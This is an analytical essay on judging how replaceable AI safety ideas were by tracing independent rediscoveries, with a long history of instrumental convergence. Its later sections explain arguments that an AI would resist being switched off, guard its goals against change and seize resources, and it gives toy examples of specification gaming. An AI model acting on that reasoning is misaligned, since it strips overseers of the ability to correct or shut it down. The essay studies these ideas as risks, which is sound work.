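# Using independent rediscovery to judge how replaceable AI safety ideas were

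## What independent rediscovery is asked to show

Much of the discussion in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm, relies on a fairly small stock of ideas that particular people put into words at particular times. If the originator of one of these ideas had never published, when would someone else have come up with it? The answer affects how much credit the originator deserves, and perhaps what a researcher today should choose to work on. Nobody can re-run history without the originator, so the next best thing is to look for other people who reached the same idea without learning it from them. *Progression of the Inevitable*, an essay on whether technology follows a fixed path, treats such cases as one of three indirect kinds of evidence. If other discoverers exist, the originator was probably less necessary than they seem.

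Two ideas make good test cases because many people have stated each one. The first is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as survival and resources. A machine built only to prove theorems and one built only to make paper clips would both do better with more computers, and neither could finish its work if someone switched it off. Writers on AI risk rely on the claim because it implies that a system could come into conflict with people even if nobody gave it a hostile goal.

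Specification gaming means that a system scores well on the objective as written but fails to do what its designers wanted. For example, a cleaning robot that earns points whenever its camera sees no dirt can earn them by covering the camera. An engineer can discover this by accident in an afternoon of experiments, whereas instrumental convergence began as reasoning about machines that did not yet exist.

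### The terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from the American sociologist Robert K. Merton. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, used "multiples" as shorthand for discoveries that scientists make independently, whether at nearly the same time or years apart. A multiple is an idea that two or more people reached without learning it from one another. An arrival is a dated occasion on which a person or group states the idea. A singleton is an idea with only one known independent arrival, so a gap in the records can make almost any idea a singleton.

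In 1874 Joseph Le Bel and Jacobus van 't Hoff each proposed that the four bonds of a carbon atom point to the corners of a tetrahedron. Kelly (2010), a writer on technology, lists this work among discoveries that different people made within about a month of each other. Without van 't Hoff, Le Bel's proposal would still have appeared, so the delay (the extra time the world would have waited for the idea without its originator) would have been about a month. Replaceability is how soon, and how surely, someone else would have supplied the idea, so van 't Hoff's was very high.

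His counterfactual importance is the difference he made to outcomes, which here means whatever chemists would have lost by waiting a month. That is presumably not much, provided Le Bel's version would have caught on. An idea can sit in print for decades without uptake, meaning without other people acting on it.

The exercise removes one man and leaves the other in place, so it doesn't show what would have happened without both. The two verdicts of "hardly necessary" therefore don't imply that the tetrahedron would have turned up with no chemist working on the problem.

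### Where the reasoning comes from

The classic collection of cases is *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), in which the American sociologists Ogburn and Thomas listed 148 inventions that several people had made at about the same time. According to Kelly, they searched scientists' biographies, correspondence and notebooks for parallel discoveries between 1420 and 1901. They found five claimants to the steamboat, and at least six men who claimed to have applied electricity to the railroad independently. They generalized from the railroad case by asking, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

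Ogburn and Thomas held that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, but it may be impossible before then. The implication, as Clancy puts it in *How common is independent discovery?*, is that when an invention is close to existing knowledge, several people are likely to have the idea at about the same time.

A list of this kind includes only cases where rediscovery happened, so it shows that multiples are possible, and even plentiful, but not what share of all inventions they make up. Later researchers have tried to measure that share. An inventor's claim to have worked independently may also be false. Several of the steamboat inventors were disputing "exclusive" rights to the invention, which gave them a strong motive to deny having learned from one another.

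Merton noted that people kept rediscovering the theory itself. He counted Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein among those who had remarked on multiples during the previous century or so, and traced the main ingredients back to Francis Bacon, some 350 years before his own paper. Yet the idea had hardly advanced, which shows that an idea can be very easy to find and still go undeveloped.

Merton went further than the 1922 list. In *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961), he treated lone discoveries as what needed explaining. He proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those that look like singletons, in a passage reproduced in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an essay on his work. On this view, most apparent singletons are multiples that were cut short, because one scientist published and the others who were close to the result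 dropped the problem. A rediscovery prevented in this way is a forestalled discovery.

Merton looked to scientists' behaviour for evidence of discoveries that did not happen because someone else made them first. Scientists keep their early work secret, rush into print and quarrel over priority, and they would have little reason to do so if nobody else were close. He cited a survey in which eminent American scientists named rivalry as the most frequent spur to their work after personal curiosity. A reviewer in the London Review of Books counted the argument from priority among Merton's more plausible ones. It shows that scientists believe they have rivals. But that belief may often be mistaken, and it will be strongest in crowded fields, while the interesting candidates for a true singleton are in fields where nobody was hurrying.

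Discoveries that were lost or ignored give better evidence. Henry Cavendish, the English natural philosopher, left many findings that other scientists did not know about when he died, and other people later rediscovered them. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity, but they were ignored until several biologists rediscovered them decades later. These cases come close to an experiment that removes the originator, since for practical purposes he was absent and others still found the same ideas, though this could take decades.

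In his 1963 paper, Merton wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, which he called poorly identified. Historians know who solved a problem but rarely how many others worked on it and failed, so they cannot say how many people, of what ability, it takes to make a solution likely within a given time. With too few people, a discovery may not be inevitable, at least for a while. This caution matters for AI safety, which had only a handful of people working on it for much of its early history. Inferring inevitability from rediscovery works for Victorian chemistry, which had many laboratories, but may be too hasty for a question that a dozen people were asking.

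Merton limited this reasoning in two ways. He rejected the old argument that all but one of the people who make the same discovery are superfluous, because it assumes that a discovery only needs to happen in order to enter science. Many discoveries go unnoticed, and a second or third statement of one raises the chance that somebody notices it. He also held that great scientists still matter. In his account, other people would eventually have made each of a genius's discoveries, but it would have taken many lesser scientists to make all of them, so a genius can still be very hard to replace.

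### Wentworth's argument for studying singletons

In 2024 the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth drew a practical lesson from this history. His argument goes roughly as follows.

1. The history of science contains a great many discoveries that several people made independently.
2. If someone else would have made a discovery shortly afterwards anyway, the person who did make it probably had little counterfactual impact.
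3. Multiples are therefore the right thing to study for anyone who wants to know which parts of humanity's path were predictable.
4. A researcher who wants high counterfactual impact should study the opposite, the discoveries that nobody else was anywhere close to making.

Lists of multiples are easy to find, but Wentworth knew of no similar list of singletons, so he offered some tentative candidates. One was Claude Shannon's information theory, the mathematics of how much a channel can transmit. The nearest earlier work Wentworth knew of was about twenty years older and had none of the core ideas. Another candidate was Einstein's special relativity, because Lorentz and Poincaré had the mathematics but did not see what it meant.

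The second premise is open to question because a short delay can matter a great deal. The premise is true by definition if "impact" means the difference between the world with the discoverer and the world without, and if short delays matter little. But suppose science makes one important discovery a year, the discoveries must come in a fixed order, and each is worth a billion dollars a year from then on. Someone who makes next year's discovery this year also brings all the later ones forward by a year. The world then has one more discovery than it otherwise would in every following year, and gains an extra billion dollars each year. Without the fixed order, the same person gains the world a billion dollars once. The delay avoided is one year in both cases, but its value differs enormously depending on whether later discoveries had to wait for this one.

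Being hard to replace also doesn't make a discovery important unless people would have been worse off without it. Morley's trisector theorem, an elegant fact about triangles, went unnoticed for some two thousand years after the Greeks could have found it, so by the test of delay it was very hard to replace. But hardly anyone would have been worse off if mathematicians had found it a century later.

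It is also hard to recognise a singleton. Einstein later wrote that special relativity was ripe for discovery in 1905, and if Merton is right about forestalled discoveries, Shannon's nearest competitors may have left their work unpublished. Wentworth's advice could survive a few wrong examples, but it also needs the remaining singletons to share something a researcher could imitate. Survivorship bias makes that hard to establish, because for each person who worked alone on a strange problem and turned out to be right, there may be many who got nowhere, and nobody compiles lists of them.

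So the argument supports less than its full conclusion. Premise 2 is a sound way to think about what one originator contributed, provided it includes the harm caused by the delay. The career advice in premise 4 needs more historical evidence than anyone has yet collected.

### Findable is not the same as true

Rediscovery can be used to argue that others could have found an idea or that the idea is correct, and people often confuse the two. Merton wrote that multiple independent discoveries confirm the truth of a discovery, but added in brackets that scientists have occasionally arrived at errors independently, a caveat that deserves more attention than he gave it.

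Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each arrived at natural selection. A reviewer in the London Review of Books described two ways of explaining such a coincidence. One is that the facts had accumulated until the theory was an irresistible inference, as a philosopher of science has argued about the tetrahedral carbon atom. The other is that the two men shared a setting. Both came from Britain, which was full of industrial competition, both remembered Thomas Malthus on population at a critical moment, and an anonymous book of 1844 had already got people discussing evolution. Either explanation makes Darwin replaceable, but only the first makes the coincidence itself a reason to think that natural selection is true.

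Two independent discoveries of an idea can be strong evidence that it is true, or almost no evidence, depending on how likely people were to hit on it if it were false. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a capable person thinking about a question has a 20% chance of hitting on a certain idea if it is true, and a 1% chance if it is false. If two people hit on it with no contact between them, each discovery multiplies the odds that the idea is true by 20, so together they multiply the odds by 400. Now suppose the idea is tempting, and people would hit on it 15% of the time even if it were false. The same two discoveries would then multiply the odds by less than 1.8. The idea was about as easy to find in both cases, so its originator was about as replaceable.

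Which case an AI safety idea resembles depends on how people came to it. Someone who reports specification gaming has usually seen a program misbehave, so each new report adds its own observation. Instrumental convergence is harder to judge this way, because several people could reason their way to it separately while relying on the same human experience of rivalry and ambition. Their agreement would then be weaker evidence about machines than it seems. The claim may well be right, but it has to be judged by the argument for it rather than by the number of people who thought of it.

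### The steps of the estimate

An estimate of how replaceable an originator was takes five steps, and an error in an early step spoils the later ones.

1. State the idea in a sentence precise enough that a reader could tell whether a given text contains it. A vague statement turns every loose forerunner into an arrival.
2. Find the arrivals and date them, including obscure ones that nobody followed up.
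3. Test whether each later arrival was independent, and give it an independence weight from 0 (the person learned the idea from the earlier source) to 1 (no contact). David Hilbert looks like an independent rival to Einstein over general relativity, since both were racing for the final equations, until one notices that Hilbert was building on proposals Einstein had already published.
4. Estimate the delay. The weighted arrivals suggest a rediscovery rate, the chance per year that someone else reaches the idea independently, and that rate needs an upward correction for forestalled discoveries.
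5. Judge what the delay would have cost. This depends on uptake, since an idea that nobody acted on could have arrived later at no loss, and also on truth: if the idea was wrong and people did act on it, the world would have been better off waiting.

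## Deciding whether two people had the same idea, and whether they had it independently

Before calculating how much later an idea would have appeared without its originator, an evaluator has to decide how broadly to state the idea and how much contact between two people rules out independent discovery. Either decision can change the conclusion from "anyone would have found it" to "nobody else came close".

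### How broadly to state the idea

Almost any idea is a multiple if it is stated broadly enough. "Artificial creatures might turn on their makers" covers *Frankenstein* and a good deal of folklore. But a statement narrow enough to include one writer's own terms and examples makes every idea a singleton. Neither extreme helps estimate how much later someone else would have had the idea.

The number of people who count as discovering that energy is conserved can range from four to twelve, depending on how strictly the idea is defined. In the best-known paper on the case, published in 1959, the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn named twelve pioneers, whom he divided into three groups (Kipnis 2014, *Thermodynamics and Mechanical Equivalent of Heat*). Mohr, Grove, Faraday and Liebig described all natural phenomena as forms of a single "force" that nothing could create or destroy.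 Carnot, Séguin, Holtzmann and Hirn held that heat and work exchange at a fixed rate, and each calculated a value for it. Only Mayer, Joule, Colding and Helmholtz combined the general claim with the numbers, between 1842 and 1847.

Eight people on Kuhn's list had the general claim, eight had the exchange rate, and four had both. Kuhn got to twelve by including people whose contemporaries or immediate successors thought they had reached "some significant part" of the idea, plus two whose work hardly anyone knew at the time. The historian Norbert Schirra required a numerical relation between different forms of energy, and his list had only the same four.

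Bowler and Morus (2020), in *The Conservation of Energy*, doubt that the pioneers all found the same thing, which a simultaneous discovery requires. They point out that these men described their findings in quite different ways. In his 1824 book, Carnot held that heat passes through a steam engine undiminished, much as water passes through a mill. Joule held that heat turns into motion. These claims contradict each other, and Carnot counts as a pioneer only because he changed his mind in private notes that became public in 1878.

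This objection is a limited problem for Kuhn, who wanted to explain why so many pieces of the idea appeared within a few decades. It matters much more for a claim about replaceability. If Joule had never lived, Mayer's papers would still have supplied a value for the mechanical equivalent of heat, but Grove's lectures on the unity of natural forces would not have.

The economist Don Patinkin used a much narrower statement of the idea when he studied John Maynard Keynes's *General Theory* (1936). The book explained how an economy can get stuck with high unemployment, and several other economists had supposedly anticipated it. In *On the Relation between Keynesian Economics and the “Stockholm School”*, Patinkin (1979) first defined the book's distinctive idea as the claim that changes in total output bring the economy into balance. If people try to save more than firms want to invest, output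 falls until the two match. Patinkin then went through what the Swedish economists of the Stockholm School had written before 1934 and did not find that idea.

Patinkin later made the requirement stricter. In *Michał Kalecki and the General Theory* (1989), he argued that scientists deserve credit for a discovery only if it is part of the "central message" of their work, so that their writings show they "really meant it". By this test, neither the Stockholm School nor the Polish economist Michał Kalecki had discovered Keynes's theory, a conclusion he had already argued for in *Anticipations of the General Theory?*. The test rules out passing remarks that look profound only in hindsight, a common problem when people look for forerunners.

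But someone has to decide what the central message is. The American economist Lawrence Klein wrote that Kalecki's system contained everything important in Keynes's, and the Cambridge economist Joan Robinson often said that Kalecki had discovered the *General Theory* first. They and Patinkin could agree about what Kalecki wrote and still disagree about whether he had Keynes's idea, because they differ over which parts of Keynes's theory are important.

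*Keynes's German Contenders 1932-1944* describes economists in Germany who developed and applied Keynesian theories before Keynes's book came out, and who rejected parts of the book when it did. Patinkin's test excludes them because their central message differed from Keynes's. That seems a serious problem for anyone who wants to know what the world would have lacked without Keynes, since these economists were already using the ideas. Patinkin was asking who deserves credit, and people who don't deserve credit for a theory can still make its author less necessary.

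It therefore makes sense to count an arrival even when the idea was not the work's central message, and to note whether it was. Someone who stated the idea in passing had at least found it, and might have developed it later if nobody else had. But a passing remark should shorten the estimated delay less than a full statement would.

There is no neutral way to decide how broadly to define an idea. The management scholar Michaël Bikard recently compiled 10,927 pairs of scientific papers that may report the same discovery. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*, he describes four measures of how alike two papers are: how often later papers cite them together, how similar their wording is, how many months separate them, and whether a journal printed them back to back. He leaves users to choose how similar two papers must be to count as twins. Critics had attacked Ogburn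 and Thomas's 1922 list for being vague about this threshold. Bikard's approach would be hard to apply to early AI safety, where many of the ideas appeared in essays and online posts, but it would still be worth publishing the threshold along with the count.

### Four levels for an AI safety idea

An idea in AI safety usually contains several claims, and a text can include one without the others, so it helps to check for each claim separately. The examples in the table are illustrative and don't describe real systems.

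| Level | What a text must contain | Specification gaming | Instrumental convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Observed instance | A report of one case | A cleaning robot covers its camera to collect points | A program takes over spare computers that its task did not call for |
| 2. General claim | A reason to expect the same thing elsewhere | Systems that push hard on a written objective tend to find ways of scoring that the designers did not want | Agents with very different final goals would seek the same means |
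| 3. Argument that it is dangerous | A reason why the general claim threatens people | A more capable system would find tricks that its designers could not spot or undo | A system with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off |
| 4. Name or research programme | A label that others can use, or a set of problems to work on | The term itself, and work on writing better objectives | The term itself, and work on systems that accept being switched off |

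People don't always reach the levels in order. Most people who found specification gaming probably started at level 1, and most who found instrumental convergence probably started at level 2. Reaching one level also doesn't mean that someone has reached the next. An economist who knows Goodhart's law, roughly that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it, has something close to level 2 of specification gaming but may never have thought about machines.

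In a made-up example, forty engineers separately watch a program cheat on its objective. Five of them work out why this should happen in general, and one of the five writes down why it would be dangerous in a much more capable system. The idea is then a multiple at levels 1 and 2 (the observation and the general explanation) and a singleton at level 3 (the warning). The observation would have been made without most of the forty, but the engineer who wrote the warning might have been hard to replace. Whether "the idea of specification gaming" was inevitable therefore depends on the level.

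In the 1870s, the economists Carl Menger, William Stanley Jevons and Léon Walras each explained prices through marginal utility, the extra satisfaction a person gets from one more unit of a good. Textbooks treat this as a classic triple discovery. Jaffé (1976), in *Menger, Jevons and Walras De-Homogenized*, accepts that Jevons and Walras had formally the same concept, but argues that grouping the three men together hides what mattered most about them.

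Walras used marginal utility as one part of a theory of general equilibrium, in which the prices in all markets depend on one another and are determined together. Jevons and Menger saw parts of this theory but never the whole. Marginal utility later became outdated as a tool, but economists still honour Walras, or argue with him, because of the larger theory. So although he was easy to replace as a source of marginal utility, his general equilibrium theory would have been much harder to get from someone else.

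So, as a rough rule, an estimate should trace an idea at the level where people actually used it, and give results for the neighbouring levels too. To judge whether AI developers would have received a particular warning in time, level 3 is the one to trace. To judge whether engineers would have noticed that their programs cheat, level 1 is enough. For names, we learn little from comparing them at level 4, since hardly anyone else would have picked the same two words. It is more useful to ask whether somebody would have supplied another name that worked as well.

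### What counts as contact

Two people who reach the same idea have always shared something, such as a language, a set of textbooks or a common worry. Merton thought that was the point of studying multiples. Scientists who had never met made the same discovery because they were "responding to much the same social and intellectual forces". Shared background of this sort makes an idea ripe for discovery, and people who have it can still reach the idea independently in the sense that matters here.

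If the second person learned the idea from the first, then without the first, neither would have stated it. A simple test of independence is whether the second person's sources would have existed without the first person. Darwin and Wallace had both read Malthus, whose work would have existed without Darwin, so their shared reading does not make Wallace dependent on him. If Wallace had relied on a letter in which Darwin explained natural selection, he would not have been independent, because the letter would not have existed without Darwin.

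Citations are the first evidence to check when applying this test to real people. A later author who cites the earlier text for the idea itself almost certainly learned it there. A citation on some other point still shows that the author had the text. A missing citation proves little, because writers forget sources or leave them out. An idea can also become so familiar that people stop citing its source, and eventually only a few remember who the source was. Merton called this obliteration by incorporation.

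The next step is to read the acknowledgements and whatever the author later said about where the idea came from. People's accounts of their own originality need care, because they usually have an interest in the answer. Merton's rule of thumb was that when a biography says a scientist cared little about priority, it will probably describe him deep in a priority dispute a few pages later.

Kuhn himself is a good example. His book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) has much in common with a 1935 book by Ludwik Fleck, a Polish-Jewish physician who held that groups of scientists share a "thought style" which shapes what they can see. Kuhn read Fleck's book around 1949 and acknowledged it in part. He said that his key insight had come in 1947, while he was reading Aristotle. But he seems to have begun describing that moment as a sudden revelation only after he learned of plans for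 an English translation of Fleck. This doesn't prove that he took the idea, but his recollection can't settle the matter without a document from 1947 to support it.

The next evidence to check is correspondence, private papers and shared meetings, which can count for independence as well as against it. Jevons published his theory of marginal utility in 1871, about a year before Walras had his own version. But Jaffé found that Walras's manuscripts go back to 1860 and contain twelve years of work on interconnected markets without any theory of marginal utility. As late as January 1872, Walras was confusing a utility curve with a demand curve. Near the end of that year Paul Piccard, a professor of mechanics at Lausanne, showed him how to treat utility mathematically. The papers therefore show that Walras had help from Piccard, and Walras said that he learned of Jevons's work soon afterwards.

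The two men also reached the idea from different starting points. Jevons began with Jeremy Bentham's idea of measuring pleasure and pain, while Walras disliked utilitarianism and was trying to complete his model of markets. People who copy an idea tend to copy its examples and terms too, so different starting points and different terms are both modest evidence of independence.

In a field as small as early AI safety, checking whether two people had been in contact probably matters more than checking their citations. If only a dozen people are thinking about a question, most of them may have met, and their conversations won't appear in a reference list. It helps to check who attended the same workshops, worked at the same institute or posted on the same mailing list in the years before the later text.

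The last check is whether both people drew on the same source text. A source that only raised the question counts as shared background, as Malthus does for Darwin and Wallace. If the source already stated the idea, both people learned it there, and the source is the real arrival. Some sources fall in between. *Kuhn Revisited*, a historian's re-examination of Kuhn's pioneers for a July 2026 conference, argues that a muddled essay by Liebig on the "vital force" in living things set both Mayer and Helmholtz thinking about energy in organisms. If so, Helmholtz would still have had Liebig's essay without Mayer, but without Liebig both men might have reached the idea later.

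The same historian extended the list to twenty and reports that virtually everyone on it had contact with some of the others or knew of their relevant work. Mayer's papers of 1842 and 1845 were much better known than scholars had thought. Kuhn had written that Mayer, Joule and Colding each worked in "complete ignorance" of the others. If the new account holds up, the most famous example of simultaneous discovery is much less independent than it looked. But the account comes from a short conference summary, and someone could have known of another's relevant work without learning the idea from it. Each of the twenty would need checking at each level of the idea.

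### Turning the evidence into a weight

The independence weight sums up the results of these checks in one number. Four anchors are enough for most purposes.

- **0:** The later author learned this claim from the earlier source. A citation for the idea itself, or a record of having read it with no sign of earlier thinking, is enough.
- **0.3:** The later author had direct contact with the earlier work and probably took something important from it, but there is some sign of separate thinking, such as a different route to the conclusion.
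- **0.7:** There is no sign that the later author learned the claim itself, but a route was open. The two moved in the same circles, perhaps, or the later author knew an early and partial version.
- **1:** There was no contact, and there is a positive reason to believe so. The later author may have finished first, or the earlier text may have been locked in a drawer.

These numbers are judgements rather than measurements, and two careful people could easily give the same case 0.3 and 0.7. On the evidence above, Kuhn would get about 0.3 relative to Fleck. Someone who believes the story about Aristotle would give Kuhn a higher number.

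A middle value for independence can mean either doubt about the facts (the second person may or may not have read the paper) or known partial influence (she read it, and it gave her half the argument). Both reduce the expected number of independent arrivals in the same way, but more evidence can resolve only the doubt, so it is useful to note which one applies.

The sum of the weights then replaces a simple count. Four later arrivals with weights of 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0 amount to two independent ones. If both middle weights are wrong by 0.2 in the same direction, the total falls to 1.6 or rises to 2.4, which shows roughly how much the judgements matter. Each arrival also needs a weight for its independence from every earlier arrival, and the lowest of these goes into the sum. A writer who never heard of the originator, but learned the idea from somebody else who had found it independently, adds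 nothing to the total.

Each weight applies to one person at one level. A researcher may learn of a particular case of specification gaming from someone else's paper and then work out alone why it would be dangerous. That researcher would get a 0 at level 1 and perhaps a 1 at level 3. The same care will be needed with Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, the two writers most closely associated with instrumental convergence, since influence at one level would not settle whether they were independent at another.

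### Trying the scheme on Einstein

The special theory of relativity makes a good first test because Einstein left an account of what he had read. The theory centres on the Lorentz transformation, a rule for converting one observer's measurements of distance and time into those of another observer moving at a steady speed. Einstein later wrote that he had known Hendrik Lorentz's important work of 1895, but not Lorentz's later work or Henri Poincaré's subsequent investigations, and that "in this sense" his own work of 1905 was independent.

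Lorentz and Poincaré had seen that the transformation was essential to Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism. Einstein claimed to have also realized that it concerned space and time in general, and that every physical theory would have to respect it. The mathematics of special relativity is therefore a multiple, reached at least three times, but its interpretation may well be a singleton.

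The weights depend on whom one removes. When judging whether Einstein was replaceable, Lorentz and Poincaré get a 1 for the mathematics, since they did not learn it from him, and removing him does not delay it. When judging whether Lorentz was replaceable, Einstein gets about 0.7, because he had read Lorentz's partial version from 1895. In both cases the evidence is Einstein's own testimony. He had no obvious reason to invent the remark that the theory was ripe for discovery, since it makes him look less necessary. His statement that he had not read the later papers is more convenient for him, and a historian would want to check it against letters and library records.

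Only David Hilbert and the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström came close to the general theory of relativity, which treats gravity as the curving of space and time. Both were arguably responding to Einstein's work in progress. Hilbert would get a 0 for the basic idea and perhaps 0.3 for the equations, because he did a good deal of his own thinking on them.

Hilbert's case also shows why an estimate must specify when the originator is assumed to disappear. Hilbert might well have completed the equations soon afterwards if Einstein had fallen ill late in 1915, but he would have had nothing to complete if Einstein had died ten years earlier. The same choice arises in AI safety whenever a writer published a rough sketch some years before the paper people usually cite. If we assume the writer disappeared after publishing the sketch, other people could still build on it, so the estimated delay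 will be too short to reflect the writer's whole contribution.

### Three ways to get the count wrong

The most common error is to count several works as independent discoveries when each took the idea from an earlier one. An idea can appear in dozens of books, in several languages and over many centuries, and still have a single origin. The earliest surviving statements that the Earth is a globe come from Plato and Aristotle, in Athens in the fourth century BC. Chinese scholars still described the Earth as square when Jesuit missionaries brought them the Greek idea in the sixteenth century. Everyone who later wrote that the Earth is round may have relied, directly or indirectly, on one discovery. In AI safety the chain is much shorter, but it can be harder to see, because an essay may repeat an argument that its author heard in conversation.

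The opposite error is to miss work because it uses another field's words. Kipnis went through about 200 papers and books from the three decades after Mayer and Joule first published, and found that "energy" and "energy conservation" were rare. The most popular term was the "mechanical equivalent of heat". Someone who searched those decades for "energy" would conclude that hardly anyone was working on energy conservation. Similarly, Jevons's "final degree of utility" and Walras's *rareté* meant the same quantity. It helps to search for the claim as an economist, a biologist or a lawyer would have put it. A search that finds only people from one's own field may have missed others.

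The third mistake is to take that advice too far and read a modern idea back into an old text. Merton called this adumbrationism. The Roman poet Lucretius, writing in the first century BC, described an early Earth that produced creatures without feet or mouths, which died out because they could not feed or breed. Elsewhere in the same poem, he explained that children can inherit features from their grandparents. A reader who knows Darwin can combine the two passages into something like natural selection. But Lucretius used the first passage to explain why the monsters had vanished, and it does not explain how one species could gradually turn into another.

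A useful check is to write the idea down in one sentence before opening the old text, then ask whether a reader at the time could have got that sentence from it. Old stories about rebellious robots mostly fail this check for instrumental convergence. If the robots rebel because they resent their masters, a reader would not learn from the story that a machine without resentment could still have a reason to resist.

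## Instrumental convergence: one line of influence or several discoveries?

Writers on AI risk usually credit instrumental convergence to Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist who published a paper on it in 2008, and Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who published one in 2012. Bostrom had read Omohundro, so his paper was not an independent discovery, and someone else had stated the idea in 2002. The four years between the two papers therefore don't show how long the idea would have been delayed without Omohundro.

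### Omohundro's route: from self-improvement to drives

Omohundro set out his argument in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), a talk he gave at a conference in San Francisco that September. The argument is about systems that understand their own workings and can change them.

1. Anything a system does, whether computing or building, uses space, time, matter and free energy (energy in a form that can do work).
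2. A system with inconsistent preferences wastes these resources. Suppose a man would rather be in San Francisco than Palo Alto, rather in Berkeley than San Francisco, and rather in Palo Alto than Berkeley. He will keep driving round the loop, spending time and fuel, and never end up better off by his own standards. Omohundro calls this kind of weakness a vulnerability.
3. A system that can change its own design has a reason to remove its vulnerabilities, including those that no situation has exposed yet.
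4. By a theorem that Omohundro adapted from the economics of rational choice, a system with no vulnerabilities behaves as if it gave every outcome a score (a utility function) and every possibility a probability, and then chose the action with the highest expected score.
5. More resources allow a higher expected score for almost any utility function. So almost any such system has a reason to use its resources efficiently, keep itself running, acquire more, and look for new ways to raise its score.

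These systems differ from animals at step 3. Omohundro described a bird that attacked its own reflection in a car bumper for hours, then came back every day for a month. Birds did not evolve among shiny bumpers, so natural selection had never removed the mistake. A machine that inspected its own design could find such a mistake before it caused harm.

Omohundro called the results "drives", and he liked to illustrate them with a chess program. A program that is switched off wins no more games, so by its own scoring, being switched off is about the worst outcome. It therefore has a reason to prevent the shutdown, even if its programmer never considered survival.

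The usual citation is Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which went online on 30 November and into print the following February. He defined drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", and argued that almost all the AI systems he considered would protect their utility functions from change. He gave an example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 talk on the paper. If a malicious arsonist talked a book-loving machine into wanting to burn books, the machine would spend its future working against everything it now cares about.

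The theorem in step 4 requires a system's choices to be consistent but does not restrict what its goals are. A system that cared only about the next second could be perfectly consistent and have no reason to survive until tomorrow. Step 5 therefore needs a separate assumption, that most goals extend into the future and that extra resources help achieve them.

### Bostrom's route: from the variety of goals to common means

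Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, started instead by asking what anyone can predict about a very intelligent machine. His first thesis, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A brilliant machine's only goal might be to count the grains of sand on a particular island, or to calculate the digits of pi forever. If the thesis is right, knowing that a machine is intelligent tells us almost nothing about its final goal.

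Bostrom argued that prediction is still possible because some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. An agent can usually do more to achieve a future goal if it survives, so it has a reason to preserve itself. It is also more likely to work for its present goal later if it still has that goal, so it has a reason to prevent changes to it. Bostrom also listed improving one's own intelligence, developing technology and acquiring resources. More intelligent agents are more likely to notice these reasons, so this way of predicting behavior should work best for the machines that worry people most.

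Bostrom took intelligence to mean, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, so he assumed the rationality that Omohundro had tried to derive. His argument therefore needs neither self-improvement nor the theorem. It covers a system that never changes its own design, provided the system already reasons well, whereas Omohundro's, if it works, covers one that starts out confused and corrects itself.

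Omohundro had already allowed for the variety of final goals on which Bostrom's argument depends. He told the 2007 audience that his drives arise "for almost any underlying fundamental goal", and listed agents that seek money, peace, happiness, chess victories and theorems. Bostrom's additions were the orthogonality thesis and a more careful statement of the claim.

Bostrom did not present the idea as his own discovery. In his sixth footnote, he calls Omohundro's two papers "pioneering". He objects to the word "drive" and says that his treatment also differs in some more substantial ways, "although the underlying idea is the same". *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) likewise describes Bostrom as refining Omohundro's drives into a thesis, and *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (Häggström, 2018) treats the two men's work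 as a single theory.

Their lists of exceptions also suggest one line of influence. In the March 2008 talk, Omohundro gave three odd cases in which a system would want to change its own utility function: when the function refers to itself, when it takes up too much storage, and when a visible commitment to retaliate would deter an enemy. Bostrom gave four cases. Three closely match Omohundro's, and the fourth is that other agents may have preferences about one's goals. Two people could make such similar lists independently, but the footnote makes that explanation unnecessary.

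Bostrom's independence weight is therefore 0, so he adds nothing to the count for the general claim. His paper may still be important, but we can't use it to estimate when the idea would have turned up without Omohundro.

Two features of Bostrom's paper did not come from Omohundro's talks, but both appear in a document from 2001. Bostrom called the shared means "convergent", whereas Omohundro used that kind of word for systems converging on a rational design. Bostrom also held that keeping one's goals is in a sense more fundamental than staying alive, because a software agent can copy itself or switch bodies.

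### Yudkowsky's "convergent subgoals"

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer on AI who worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His nearly book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) describes how to design an AI that would help people rather than harm them. In a short section titled "Convergent Subgoals", he wrote that some subgoals are "convergent across multiple possible supergoals" (final goals) and will appear even if nobody designs them in.

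Yudkowsky argues that a typical goal system needs the future to contain some capable entity with the same goals. The entity need not be the system itself, and one that had just arrived from the star Aldebaran would do equally well. Staying alive is an easy way to make sure that such an entity exists, so in his account, much as in Bostrom's, a system would try to survive in order to see its goals carried out.

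Yudkowsky also treated converting matter into computers as a convergent subgoal. Turning the whole solar system into computing hardware might help a system meet its goal only slightly better, but a system with no goals about the present arrangement of things, including people, would still do it. He called this the primary reason for making sure the first superintelligent AI was friendly. This is level 3 on the scale in the previous section.

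The section also describes limits to convergence that later writers had to rediscover or argue about. Once a system achieves a one-time goal that no later event can undo, it has no further use for its own existence. A mind whose goal is to end itself will not seek to survive. He also wrote that a subgoal's usefulness for most goals "doesn't lend the subgoal magical powers in any specific goal system". In a footnote, he suggested measuring how many of the decisions resulting from a population of possible goals are convergent.

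The passage states the idea by any reasonable test. It would probably fail Patinkin's stricter test for deserving credit, because it takes up about three pages in a document of nearly 300, and Yudkowsky wrote that convergent subgoals were "not a killer problem" for his project. But it still counts as an arrival at the idea, and it moves the date of the general claim from 2007 back to 2001.

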